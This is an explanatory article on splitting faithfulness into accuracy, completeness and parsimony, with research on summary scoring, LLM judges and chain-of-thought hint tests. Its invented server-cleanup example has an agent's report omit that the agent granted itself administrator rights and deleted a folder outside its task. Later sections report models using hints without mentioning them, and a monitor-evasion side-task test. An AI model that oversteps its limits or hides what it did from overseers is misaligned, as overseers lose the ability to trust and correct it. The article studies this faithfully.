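# Splitting faithfulness into accuracy, completeness and parsimony

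## What faithfulness means and the three questions it contains

In AI research, faithfulness is the degree to which a text or diagram truly represents its subject. The subject may be a document, a computation inside a neural network, or the actions of an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. People rely on the text or diagram because checking the subject itself is slow, difficult or impossible. For example, a doctor reads a summary of a patient's record instead of the record, and an engineer reads an agent's report on a night's work instead of the log.

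Such a stand-in can contain something false. It can also be entirely true but omit a fact the reader needs, or bury that fact under unnecessary remarks. Asking whether it is faithful therefore means asking whether its content is true (accuracy), whether it includes what matters (completeness), and whether everything in it is needed (parsimony). The courtroom oath covers accuracy and completeness. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) uses similar wording to split the fidelity of an explanation into soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). Other fields have made similar splits under other names, and the parts do not always match.

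### Account and target

An *account* here is any text or diagram meant to represent something else, and its *target* is whatever it is about. Nobody can score an account before settling on its target. Suppose a model summarizes a court judgment and every sentence of the summary agrees with the judgment. The summary is an accurate account of the judgment, but it is no evidence of how the model wrote the summary. The model may have worked through the judgment or repeated newspaper coverage of the case from its training data.

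Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied this gap in systems that retrieve documents, answer a question and cite the documents as sources. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that states this. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer. But the model may have known the answer from training and looked for a matching document afterwards, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is the same either way. They therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. They found post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. Other researchers had been using "answer faithfulness" for the support condition alone.

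What counts as evidence also depends on the target. A checker can read a document or an agent's log line by line. But when the target is a computation, researchers usually have to infer what influenced an answer, for instance by changing part of the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Faithful and convincing

A second distinction separates faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers who build explanations of language models often fail to distinguish the two. They were discussing explanations of single predictions, and their example is a court that uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The worst case may be that the judge mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning.

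Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users will soon trust the good-looking explanations and distrust the odd ones, and they will make better decisions as a result, even though every explanation is false because the highlighted words played no part in producing the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users does not show that explanations are faithful. They argue that human approval does not show this either, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not have needed the explanation.

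Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe two extreme kinds of explanation. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Asking people for their own reasons and presenting these as the model's would convince everybody, even though those reasons have nothing to do with the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and a critic can always find a case where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg asked instead for graded measures, and a ratio is one such measure.

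### Three ratios and one report

Suppose an account contains *n* separate statements, of which *t* are true of the target. Suppose the reader needs *m* facts about the target, and true statements in the account supply *d* of them at least once. If each statement carries one fact, then:

- accuracy is *t*/*n*, the share of the statements that are true;
- completeness is *d*/*m*, the share of the needed facts that the account includes;
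- parsimony is *d*/*t*, the share of the true statements that supply a needed fact for the first time.

In an invented example, an agent spends a night clearing old files from a company's server. The next morning an *overseer*, the person or system that decides whether to trust or correct the agent, needs eight facts from the agent's log. The agent's report makes ten statements. One is false, because it says the job ended at two o'clock when the log shows four. Three are true but irrelevant, such as a remark on how the company names its folders. The other six state needed facts, but two of them state the same fact, so the overseer learns only five. The report omits the other three: a backup failed, the agent gave itself administrator rights, and it deleted a folder outside its task.

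Nine of the ten statements are true, so accuracy is 9/10. Completeness is 5/8. Parsimony is 5/9, because only five of the nine true statements give the overseer something new and needed. The parsimony count excludes the false statement, so only accuracy penalizes it. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring summaries, uses a different convention for conciseness. It divides the number of sentences that match a needed fact, including repeats, by the total number of sentences. This report would score 6/10 on that measure, which penalizes the false statement a second time but does not penalize the repetition.

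The plain average of the three ratios is 0.69. A report of just two statements, both true and both needed, scores 1 for accuracy, 1/4 for completeness and 1 for parsimony. Its average is higher, at 0.75, although it omits six of the eight facts. A third report states all eight needed facts once each and adds eight falsehoods. Its accuracy is 1/2 and its other two scores are 1, which gives it the highest average, 0.83. A harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, moves the two-statement report to last place at 0.50 but still puts the half-false report first at 0.75. An overseer who knows that completeness is low can go back to the log, and one who knows that accuracy is low can check each statement before acting on it, but an average of 0.69 doesn't show which score is low.

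Even the separate ratios don't show how much the omitted facts matter. Completeness would still be 5/8 if the report had mentioned the administrator rights and omitted three trivial items from the list of eight. Whoever draws up the list can give some facts more weight than others, but the weights depend on what the reader needs, which can't be determined from the target. Completeness and parsimony therefore require a decision about what matters, whereas accuracy requires only the account and the target. A security officer and an accountant reading the same log would decide differently. Kulesza and colleagues avoided the problem in 2013 by defining completeness as the extent to which an explanation describes *all* of the underlying system. By that definition, the most complete report is a copy of the entire log.

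### Judges

Researchers often leave the counting to a *judge*, a language model they prompt to grade another model's output. A *coarse judge* returns one verdict or score for the whole account, such as four out of five. A *fine-grained judge* checks the account part by part. For the server report, it would check each of the ten statements against the log and then look for each of the eight needed facts in the report.

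Finer judging does not necessarily produce a better overall score. Song and colleagues compared their fine-grained method with G-Eval, a coarse judge, on the factual accuracy of news summaries that people had already graded. Both methods ran on GPT-4, and their rank correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at 0.839 and 0.834. Unlike G-Eval, the fine-grained method also identified which sentences contained errors, with a balanced accuracy of 86.4% (the average of its success rates on sentences with and without errors). Judges can also raise false alarms by flagging sound accounts, so a high rate of caught errors means little unless the false-alarm rate is known too.

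### One word, two uses

Some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy alone. This *narrow* use is common in work on summarization. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reported that neural systems often produce unfaithful summaries, meaning summaries that contain material with no basis in the source document. Terminology varies even within the narrow use, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists faithfulness, factual errors and factual consistency as terms that different researchers had applied to the same phenomenon.

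The *broad* use also includes completeness, and sometimes parsimony. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, names soundness and completeness as the two usual measures of an explanation's fidelity. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, define both exactly for cases where a model answers a question and explains its answer. The explanation is sound if every factor it credits had a causal effect on the answer, and complete if it credits every factor that did. It is unfaithful if it fails either condition.

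In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) apply a broad notion of faithfulness to a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They ask whether each step follows from the steps before it and whether all the essential steps are present. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) set out three principles for explaining a system to its users: be sound, be complete, but don't overwhelm.

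| Work | Nearest to accuracy | Nearest to completeness | Nearest to parsimony | What "faithfulness" or "fidelity" covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | faithfulness | completeness | conciseness | accuracy |
| Lyu and colleagues | faithfulness | completeness | minimality | accuracy; some researchers also require completeness |
| Kulesza and colleagues, 2013 | soundness | completeness | none | both |
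| Kulesza and colleagues, 2015 | soundness | completeness | not overwhelming the user | both |
| Luo and colleagues | soundness | completeness | none | both |
| Mittal and Arike | causality | coverage | none | both |

The columns match only roughly. Mittal and Arike's causality concerns the logic of the written steps, so a chain could pass their test without matching anything that happened inside the model. "Don't overwhelm" concerns the reader's attention, and even a report with no wasted words can be too much for a reader to take in.

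Part of the disagreement in this field comes from the two uses of "faithful." Luo and colleagues reproduce an earlier case from Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job. The model favored the woman in roughly seven of ten trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else in their descriptions, it favored the other candidate, now the woman, about as often. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender. If skills and age did play some part in the choice, then everything in the explanations was true. A researcher with the narrow use would call them faithful but incomplete, while one with the broad use would call them unfaithful, even if the two agreed on every fact about the model.

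### What remains in dispute

Even if researchers agreed on the vocabulary, criteria for faithfulness could still conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines explanations that point to the parts of an input behind a model's decision. It proves that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

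An invented loan model shows how this happens with two of the three. The model gives an applicant a 90% score for denial because of a late payment, high debt and a low income. One explanation names the late payment and the other names the low income. Sufficiency measures how well the score holds up when only the named factor is kept. The score is 60% with the late payment alone and 50% with the low income alone, so the late payment is the more faithful explanation by this criterion. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the named factor is deleted. The score falls only to 85% without the late payment, but it falls to 65% without the low income because in this model debt counts for much only when income is low. By this criterion, the low income is the more faithful explanation.

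Neither criterion is wrong, because a bare list of factors can mean either "these were enough for the decision" or "the decision depended on these". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified" until someone specifies what the explanation means, and that this choice should depend on the explanation's purpose.

Their own case is American credit law, which requires lenders to give reasons when they turn an applicant down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, touches on all three questions. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It still lets lenders choose among methods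 for picking the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined one procedure for doing this, proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices and left others open.

Researchers disagree about whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful. Song and colleagues keep the narrow meaning of faithfulness and score completeness and conciseness separately, so that one kind of failure doesn't mask another. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also distinguish omission from unfaithfulness, but their reason is specific to reasoning that models write out in words. A network's computation is spread across many components at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to compress and select. They therefore object to tests that plant a hint in the prompt and mark the reasoning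 unfaithful whenever it fails to mention the hint. Luo and colleagues take almost the opposite position, since omitted influences are the failure they most want to remove.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, consider an explanation faithful to the extent that reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test but treats it mainly as a measure of usefulness, though it allows that the test can also count as a special case of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's system of random highlights is a reason for caution about any measure based on usefulness. It is a weaker objection to these prediction tests, because the highlights helped users judge whether an answer was right but would have done little to help them predict what the model would do next.

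## The case for three separate scores, from summarization

Researchers who evaluate summaries have used separate scores longer than anyone else who studies faithful accounts. Their case for splitting the score began when some of them found that one grade for a whole summary was a poor measure even of accuracy alone.

### From whole summaries to small units

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Nearly three quarters reported no human grading of such summaries. Of the 44 that reported some, 37 collected a single judgment on the whole summary, either a rating or a choice between two summaries. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well their graders agreed.

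Krishna and colleagues then compared two ways of grading the same 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical articles, with three graders for each summary. In the first, graders rated the factual accuracy of the whole summary. In the second, the researchers split each sentence at its conjunctions and punctuation into roughly clause-sized pieces. Graders marked each piece as supported by the source or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported pieces. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation among graders of the same summary averaged 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-level scores. For the stories alone, it fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Part of this drop is probably arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single rating.

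Grading clause by clause takes more work than rating whole summaries, but graders could skip much of it. Scores based on a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as scores based on all of them, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89 (1 means identical rankings). Clause-by-clause grading and whole-summary ratings put the summarization systems in the same order, so someone who only wants to know which system is more accurate on average could use whole-summary ratings. Those ratings are much less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular summary, and they don't show where its errors are.

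Whole-summary verdicts can also hide errors. Most benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, yet they collect one yes-or-no label per summary from human graders. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether graders follow that rule. They had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then combined the verdicts for each summary by taking either the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence fails, or the average. The human labels correlated better with the average than with the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. A reviewer checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right. If so, an automatic checker that agrees closely with their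 labels may be missing the same errors.

### Scoring by key facts

Checking each sentence of a summary for errors doesn't reveal what the summary leaves out. Song and colleagues (2024) look for omissions with a list of *key facts*, short sentences that each state one important piece of information. People write the list where possible. Otherwise, a language model extracts it from a reference summary, which serves as a model answer.

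A judge then does two jobs. It first compares each sentence of the summary with the source and gives it one of nine labels. Seven of these name a kind of factual error:

- *out of context*: material that is not in the source;
- *entity*: the wrong person or thing;
- *predicate*: the wrong action or relation;
- *circumstance*: the wrong time, place or manner;
- *coreference*: a pronoun that points to the wrong thing;
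- *discourse link*: a wrong connection between statements, such as a false cause;
- *grammatical*: wording too garbled to carry the meaning.

The other two labels are "other error" and "no error". The judge's second job is to go through the key facts and decide whether a reader could infer each one from the summary and, if so, from which sentences. Three ratios follow:

- faithfulness, here meaning accuracy = sentences with no factual error / all sentences in the summary;
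- completeness = key facts that match at least one sentence / all key facts;
- conciseness, the nearest measure to parsimony = sentences that match at least one key fact / all sentences in the summary.

In Song and colleagues' example, a summary has three sentences and the list has four key facts. One sentence is free of error, three key facts appear, and two sentences match a key fact, so the summary scores 1/3 for accuracy, 3/4 for completeness and 2/3 for parsimony. At least one of the sentences that match a key fact must therefore also contain an error. That sentence lowers the accuracy score but counts in full toward completeness and parsimony.

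Finer judging had produced almost no gain in the overall accuracy score, but the two methods differed widely on completeness. The newer method's completeness scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human scores, against 0.31 for G-Eval, the coarse judge. For conciseness, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.31. The comparison favors the newer method, because the human scores came from the same key facts that it received, and because G-Eval had no completeness score, so Song and colleagues used its coherence rating instead. When GPT-4 had to extract the key facts itself, the completeness correlation fell to 0.57, still well above G-Eval's. Song and colleagues also rewrote G-Eval's prompts to ask about completeness and conciseness directly, but its correlations were still lower than the newer method's.

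The error labels are less reliable than the ratios. GPT-4 identified the right kind of error 42% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Later researchers have mostly kept the ratios. *DUALVIEW* (2026) has a model predict all three ratios for a summary, and *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses the completeness and conciseness scores.

### Which systems fail on which part

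A single score is not enough for summarization because systems have ranked differently on accuracy, completeness and parsimony. When Song and colleagues scored eight models on 100 news articles in 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo was the most accurate, GPT-4-turbo the most complete and GPT-4o the most concise. GPT-4o was the newest of the three, but it scored below GPT-3.5-turbo on both accuracy and completeness.

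*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with human graders, nine systems and 225 texts from nine fields, including news, medical papers and meetings. It used texts on which at least one system had probably invented something. Accuracy still averaged 91.1%, but completeness averaged only 50.4% and conciseness 76.2%. The most accurate system, Claude 2.1, ranked fifth of nine for completeness.

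On texts other than dialogues, average accuracy was about the same for short texts (92.1%) and long ones (93.1%), but completeness fell from 67.0% to 31.7%. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the systems handled long texts as well as short ones, and would have missed that they left out about two thirds of the key facts in the long texts.

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger and more recent comparison, in which 28 models summarized 1,800 conversations, including customer service calls, medical consultations, screenplays and meetings. Accuracy ranged only from 91.0% to 96.4% across the models, but completeness ranged from 42.2% to 81.7%.

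| Study | System | Accuracy (%) | Completeness (%) | Conciseness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Claude 2.1 | 97.4 | 50.4 | 80.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | 96.8 | 66.3 | 85.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 96.3 | 59.6 | 76.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GLM-4.6-Thinking | 95.5 | 61.7 | 85.8 |

The two studies used different texts and counted accuracy differently, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, completeness rose by 22 points while accuracy did not change measurably. A researcher who measured only faithfulness in the narrow sense of accuracy would miss this improvement.

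Zhou and colleagues also found a trade-off. Models that write out reasoning before they answer were more complete and concise than similar models that don't, but no more accurate, and sometimes less. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 9.1 points higher than the ordinary version in completeness and 6.7 higher in conciseness, but 1.4 lower in accuracy. The average of the three scores rose by almost five points, even though the share of false statements rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. That increase of about 30% could matter a great deal in a medical summary.

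Work on the leading models of early 2026 also supports separate scores, though its categories differ slightly. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare human-written summaries with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On five-point scales, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies ranked models level with people because they asked only for an overall preference, which mixes fluency with content. Their own graders also ranked the human summaries first overall, so an overall question doesn't always mislead, but it could not have shown where the models were ahead.

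### The counting unit

An accuracy percentage depends on whether the researcher counts sentences, claims or whole summaries. Suppose a summary has five sentences. One contains four claims, one of them false, and the other four contain one true claim each. Accuracy is 4/5 by sentence, 7/8 by claim, and zero under the strict rule for whole summaries.

The sentence score also depends on where the errors fall. If the summary contained two false claims, accuracy by claim would be 6/8 wherever they were. Accuracy by sentence would be 4/5 if both were in the long sentence and 3/5 if they were in different sentences. A writer could raise the original sentence score from 4/5 to 7/8 by breaking the long sentence into four, without correcting anything.

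Conciseness changes even more. Suppose the long sentence contains one key fact and three asides, and each of the four short sentences contains one key fact. All five sentences match a key fact, so conciseness is 100% when counted by sentence, even though three of the eight claims are unnecessary.

Long sentences of this kind are normal. Zhang and colleagues split more than 10,000 summary sentences from two datasets into separate claims and found about five per sentence. Human graders had approved many of these sentences as a whole. In 13.9% of the approved sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other, all five of the study's judges found at least one unsupported claim. A reviewer checked 20 of these cases and confirmed nine. In one, the summary said a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source said only that "the ayes have it".

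Completeness has the same problem, because the source can also be divided into few claims or many. If a source says that a council approved a budget on Monday by seven votes to two, one model might extract a single claim and another three: the approval, the day and the vote. If a summary mentions only the approval, a lenient checker would give it full credit against the first list and one third against the second. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-27b extracted an average of 13.95 claims per article and GPT-4o 22.44 from the same articles. The ranking of the summarizing models stayed stable whichever model extracted the claims, but their absolute scores differed, so a completeness of 80% means little without the list of claims used to calculate it.

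Splitting text into smaller units can make scores less reliable, because the splitting can introduce errors. Lee and colleagues tested FActScore, an automatic checker that splits text into individual claims. Its accuracy scores had almost no correlation with human scores in any of the nine fields, while a judge working sentence by sentence reached correlations between 0.38 and 0.63. They blamed the splitting step, which produced overlapping and false claims. Splitting has since improved. Zhou and colleagues used a newer model to split their summaries into 1.1 million claims, and a vote among three other models flagged only 0.22% of the claims as misstating the summary they came from.

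### Who decides which facts are key

The main objection to the three scores is that completeness and conciseness depend on who writes the list of key facts. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher needs its methods and statistics, while a family doctor needs to know what to tell patients and who should not have the vaccine. A summary that is complete for one could be nearly useless to the other. On this view, "75% complete" describes how well the summary fits somebody's list, and the percentage makes the score look more objective than it is.

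One reply is to settle in advance which information is important. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) defines a good selection as "all and only important information" and has graders compare each summary with a reference summary, which they treat as correct. The graders then all work from the same list of important information, but the author of the reference summary still has to choose what goes on it.

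Other researchers use models to decide which facts matter. *MAD-Fact* (2025) asks several strong models the same question and gives more weight to facts that appear in more of their answers. However, agreement among models is weak evidence that a fact matters to people. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize the same documents at lengths from 200 words down to 10, assuming that a model drops the least important content first. The models were consistent in what they kept, but their choices only weakly matched the judgments of 18 human experts.

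This also affects the large comparison by Zhou and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the key facts and then reviewed its own list. Four of the researchers checked only the facts it had rejected, and restored 1,659. The final list has 27,631 facts, so Gemini alone chose about 94% of them. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 therefore measures better coverage of facts that Gemini selected as important. The gain probably reflects something human readers would value too, but the study did not test this.

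Another option is to weight facts by importance. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), a judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the user's question and for how central it is to the topic. These ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving *r* and *s*, and importance is α*r* + β*s*. The highest-ranking facts form the list that an answer should cover. Suppose one fact gets 5 for relevance and 2 for centrality, and another gets 2 and 5. With α and β both at 0.5, the two facts tie at 0.625. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.2, the first scores 0.85 and the second 0.40. Whoever sets α and β therefore still has to decide what matters. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) also recommends weighting claims by importance, but acknowledges that it is "not entirely clear where the weight values come from".

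Cachola and colleagues instead score completeness and a form of conciseness for one reader at a time. Their Persona Recall has a model list what a reader with a given job and question would need from the source, then measures how much of that the summary supplies. Persona Precision measures the share of the summary's statements that are relevant to that reader. This answers the objection, and older evidence suggests that a stated purpose helps. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), people agreed on about twice as many important sentences per article when they had a set of questions for the summary to answer.

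The available tools don't yet implement the idea well. Cachola and colleagues added sentences from unrelated documents to summaries, which should lower any score that penalizes irrelevant material, but Persona Precision did not fall reliably with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. They also had 20 volunteers submit questions from their own work and rank the resulting summaries. The automatic scores tested agreed poorly with the volunteers' rankings.

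The objection does show that completeness and conciseness scores need a named reader and a published list of key facts, but it does not favor going back to a single grade. A person who gives a summary four out of five has also decided what matters, without leaving a list for others to dispute. With a published list, a doctor who thinks the key facts omit a drug's side effects can add them and recalculate completeness without changing the accuracy score.

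### What judges encode beyond their scores

Asking for separate scores is worthwhile only if judges can tell the criteria apart. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for evidence of this inside two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The judges scored 1,600 news summaries, which experts had already rated, from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Consistency is close to accuracy, and relevance is about whether the summary keeps the important content, but coherence and fluency don't match any of the three questions.

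Haldar and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave its score. They analyzed this activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses it as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they kept the features that were active unusually often on summaries the experts had rated either highly or poorly, which left between 42 and 87 features. They then used a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the expert rating from those features. They fitted it on 1,280 of the summaries and tested it on the other 320.

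Haldar and colleagues found that the features differed by criterion. When they selected features for the same criterion on two separate halves of the data, the overlap was 0.86 for Gemma 3 and 0.83 for Qwen 3.5. When they compared features for two different criteria, the overlap was only 0.62 and 0.40, respectively. The judges were therefore not applying one general impression of quality to every question.

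The probes also agreed with the experts better than the judges' reported scores did in seven of eight cases. The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement. For Qwen 3.5, agreement on consistency was 0.53 for the reported scores and 0.69 for the probe. The gains on relevance were small enough to be noise. The widest gap was on fluency, where agreement for Gemma 3 was -0.42 for the reported scores and 0.56 for the probe. The prompt may partly explain this gap, since it included an instruction to look for formatting problems and all the summaries were in lowercase.

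The probes had an advantage because they learned from expert ratings and the judges did not. Haldar and colleagues checked for this by fitting a similar model to the judges' reported output, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The summaries came from systems older than today's language models, and summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and the test data. The results are also correlational, so they show that information about quality was present in the judges just before they answered, but not that the judges used it to choose their scores.

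## Chain of thought: whether an unmentioned influence makes reasoning unfaithful

A checker can compare a summary with its source and list what the summary leaves out. Omissions from a chain of thought are harder to find, because it is supposed to describe the model's computation, and nobody can list everything that influenced an answer. Researchers therefore introduce one known influence and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

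### The hint test

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A typical *hint test* has four steps:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
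3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. A judge reads the chain of thought in each of these cases and decides whether it mentions the cue as a reason.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which the chain mentions the cue. The cue was the only change to the prompt, so it probably caused the switch. The score is in effect a completeness test for a single fact. It doesn't test accuracy, since a chain that mentions the professor and adds five invented reasons would pass.

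Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied the test to models that write long chains of thought before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, Claude's rate was 44% lower and R1's 32% lower than on the easier MMLU. For hints that presented the answer as information the model had accessed without authorization, Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported rates of 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

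These figures depend on the judge in the fourth step, the classifier that decides what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues that a number such as R1's 39% is therefore not an objective property of the model.

### A weaker signal on newer models

If a model ignores the cue, there is nothing to judge in the third step. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They report that Claude Opus 4 showed signs of reliably ignoring the cues and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

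The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, supports only part of this account. Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithfulness, because its best earlier ones relied on subtle misbehavior that it no longer regularly saw in recent models. The passage doesn't mention ignored cues. Anthropic still expected the model's reasoning to be faithful enough to be useful for safety, partly because its staff had reviewed data from late in training and found no reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model did next. This kind of review is better at catching false statements of intent than influences the model never mentions.

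Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones, but they still follow some. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports a replication on 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at a rate well above baseline, but they followed complex hints, which take some computation to use, at close to the baseline rate. How often a model followed hints was a poor predictor of how often it concealed them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was mid-range on concealment, while GPT-5.5 concealed hints most often but followed them only moderately often.

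The contrast between simple and complex hints matters to an overseer because a model can use a leaked answer without writing anything down, however hard the question is, while a task that takes many steps forces it to put intermediate results into its chain of thought. Similarly, when Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, the model revealed the side task whenever it wrote out its reasoning. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, cautions that the argument about many-step tasks shows only that the relevant information must be somewhere in the chain, and that people might still be unable to understand it.

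### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava count a missing hint as incompleteness, not unfaithfulness, so they would object to the test even if every model followed hints. An earlier essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, similarly argues that a person's decision can depend on so many factors that listing them all would take a huge number of words, and that nobody expects a human explanation to include every one.

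Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, with three sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning. They used three types of hint:

- *Professor*: a sentence that attributes the answer to a Stanford professor;
- *Metadata*: the answer in XML, a format meant for computers to read;
- *Black Squares*: a black square beside the correct option in some worked examples, and beside the hinted option in the real question.

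When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time, except with two larger models on one set of questions, where the rate was as low as 65%. For Metadata and Black Squares, nearly every chain omitted the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava then applied two rival measures of faithfulness to the chains that had failed. *Filler Tokens* replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. *Faithfulness through Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (FUR) trains the model to forget one step at a time and counts the chain as faithful if forgetting any single step changes the answer the model gives without a chain. Filler Tokens counted more than 20% of the failed chains as faithful in many settings, and about 60% in the best case. For Llama-3.2-3B, FUR counted at least half of the chains it could assess as faithful in every setting.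 Other rates were much lower, and for Gemma on one set of questions with the Professor hint, neither measure counted any of the 83 failed chains as faithful.

These passes are weaker evidence than they look, because both measures test only whether the reasoning affected the answer, not whether it is true or complete. Suppose a hint leads the model to write a bad argument for B, and that argument then determines the answer. Replacing the argument with dots would change the answer, so the chain would pass Filler Tokens even though it gives poor reasons and doesn't mention the professor. Someone reading the chain still wouldn't learn why the model chose B.

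The judge was another weakness. Zaman and Srivastava labeled 100 chains by hand and compared their labels with the judge's. The percentages they report imply that they found a mention of the hint in 16 chains and the judge in 14, but that they agreed on only five of these. The overall share of chains without a mention was therefore similar (86% by the judge's labels and 84% by theirs), even though nine of the judge's 14 mentions were wrong. These errors matter because the rival measures assess individual chains, and 11 of the 86 chains that the judge labeled as not mentioning the hint did mention it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the results barely changed.

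### More samples, more mentions

Zaman and Srivastava's next argument is about repeated attempts. If a model omits the hint only because a chain of thought is a compressed account, then some of its other chains for the same question should include it. They sampled 128 chains per question and calculated *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint:

faithful@*k* = E[1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

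Here *n* is the number of sampled chains in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and *c* is the number of those that mention the hint. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and E is the average over all questions. The fraction is the probability that none of *k* chains drawn at random mentions the hint.

If 2 of 20 chains mention the hint, the result is 10% for *k* = 1 (1 − 18/20), about 45% for *k* = 5 (1 − 8,568/15,504), and about 76% for *k* = 10. In the experiment, Gemma with the Professor hint reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%.

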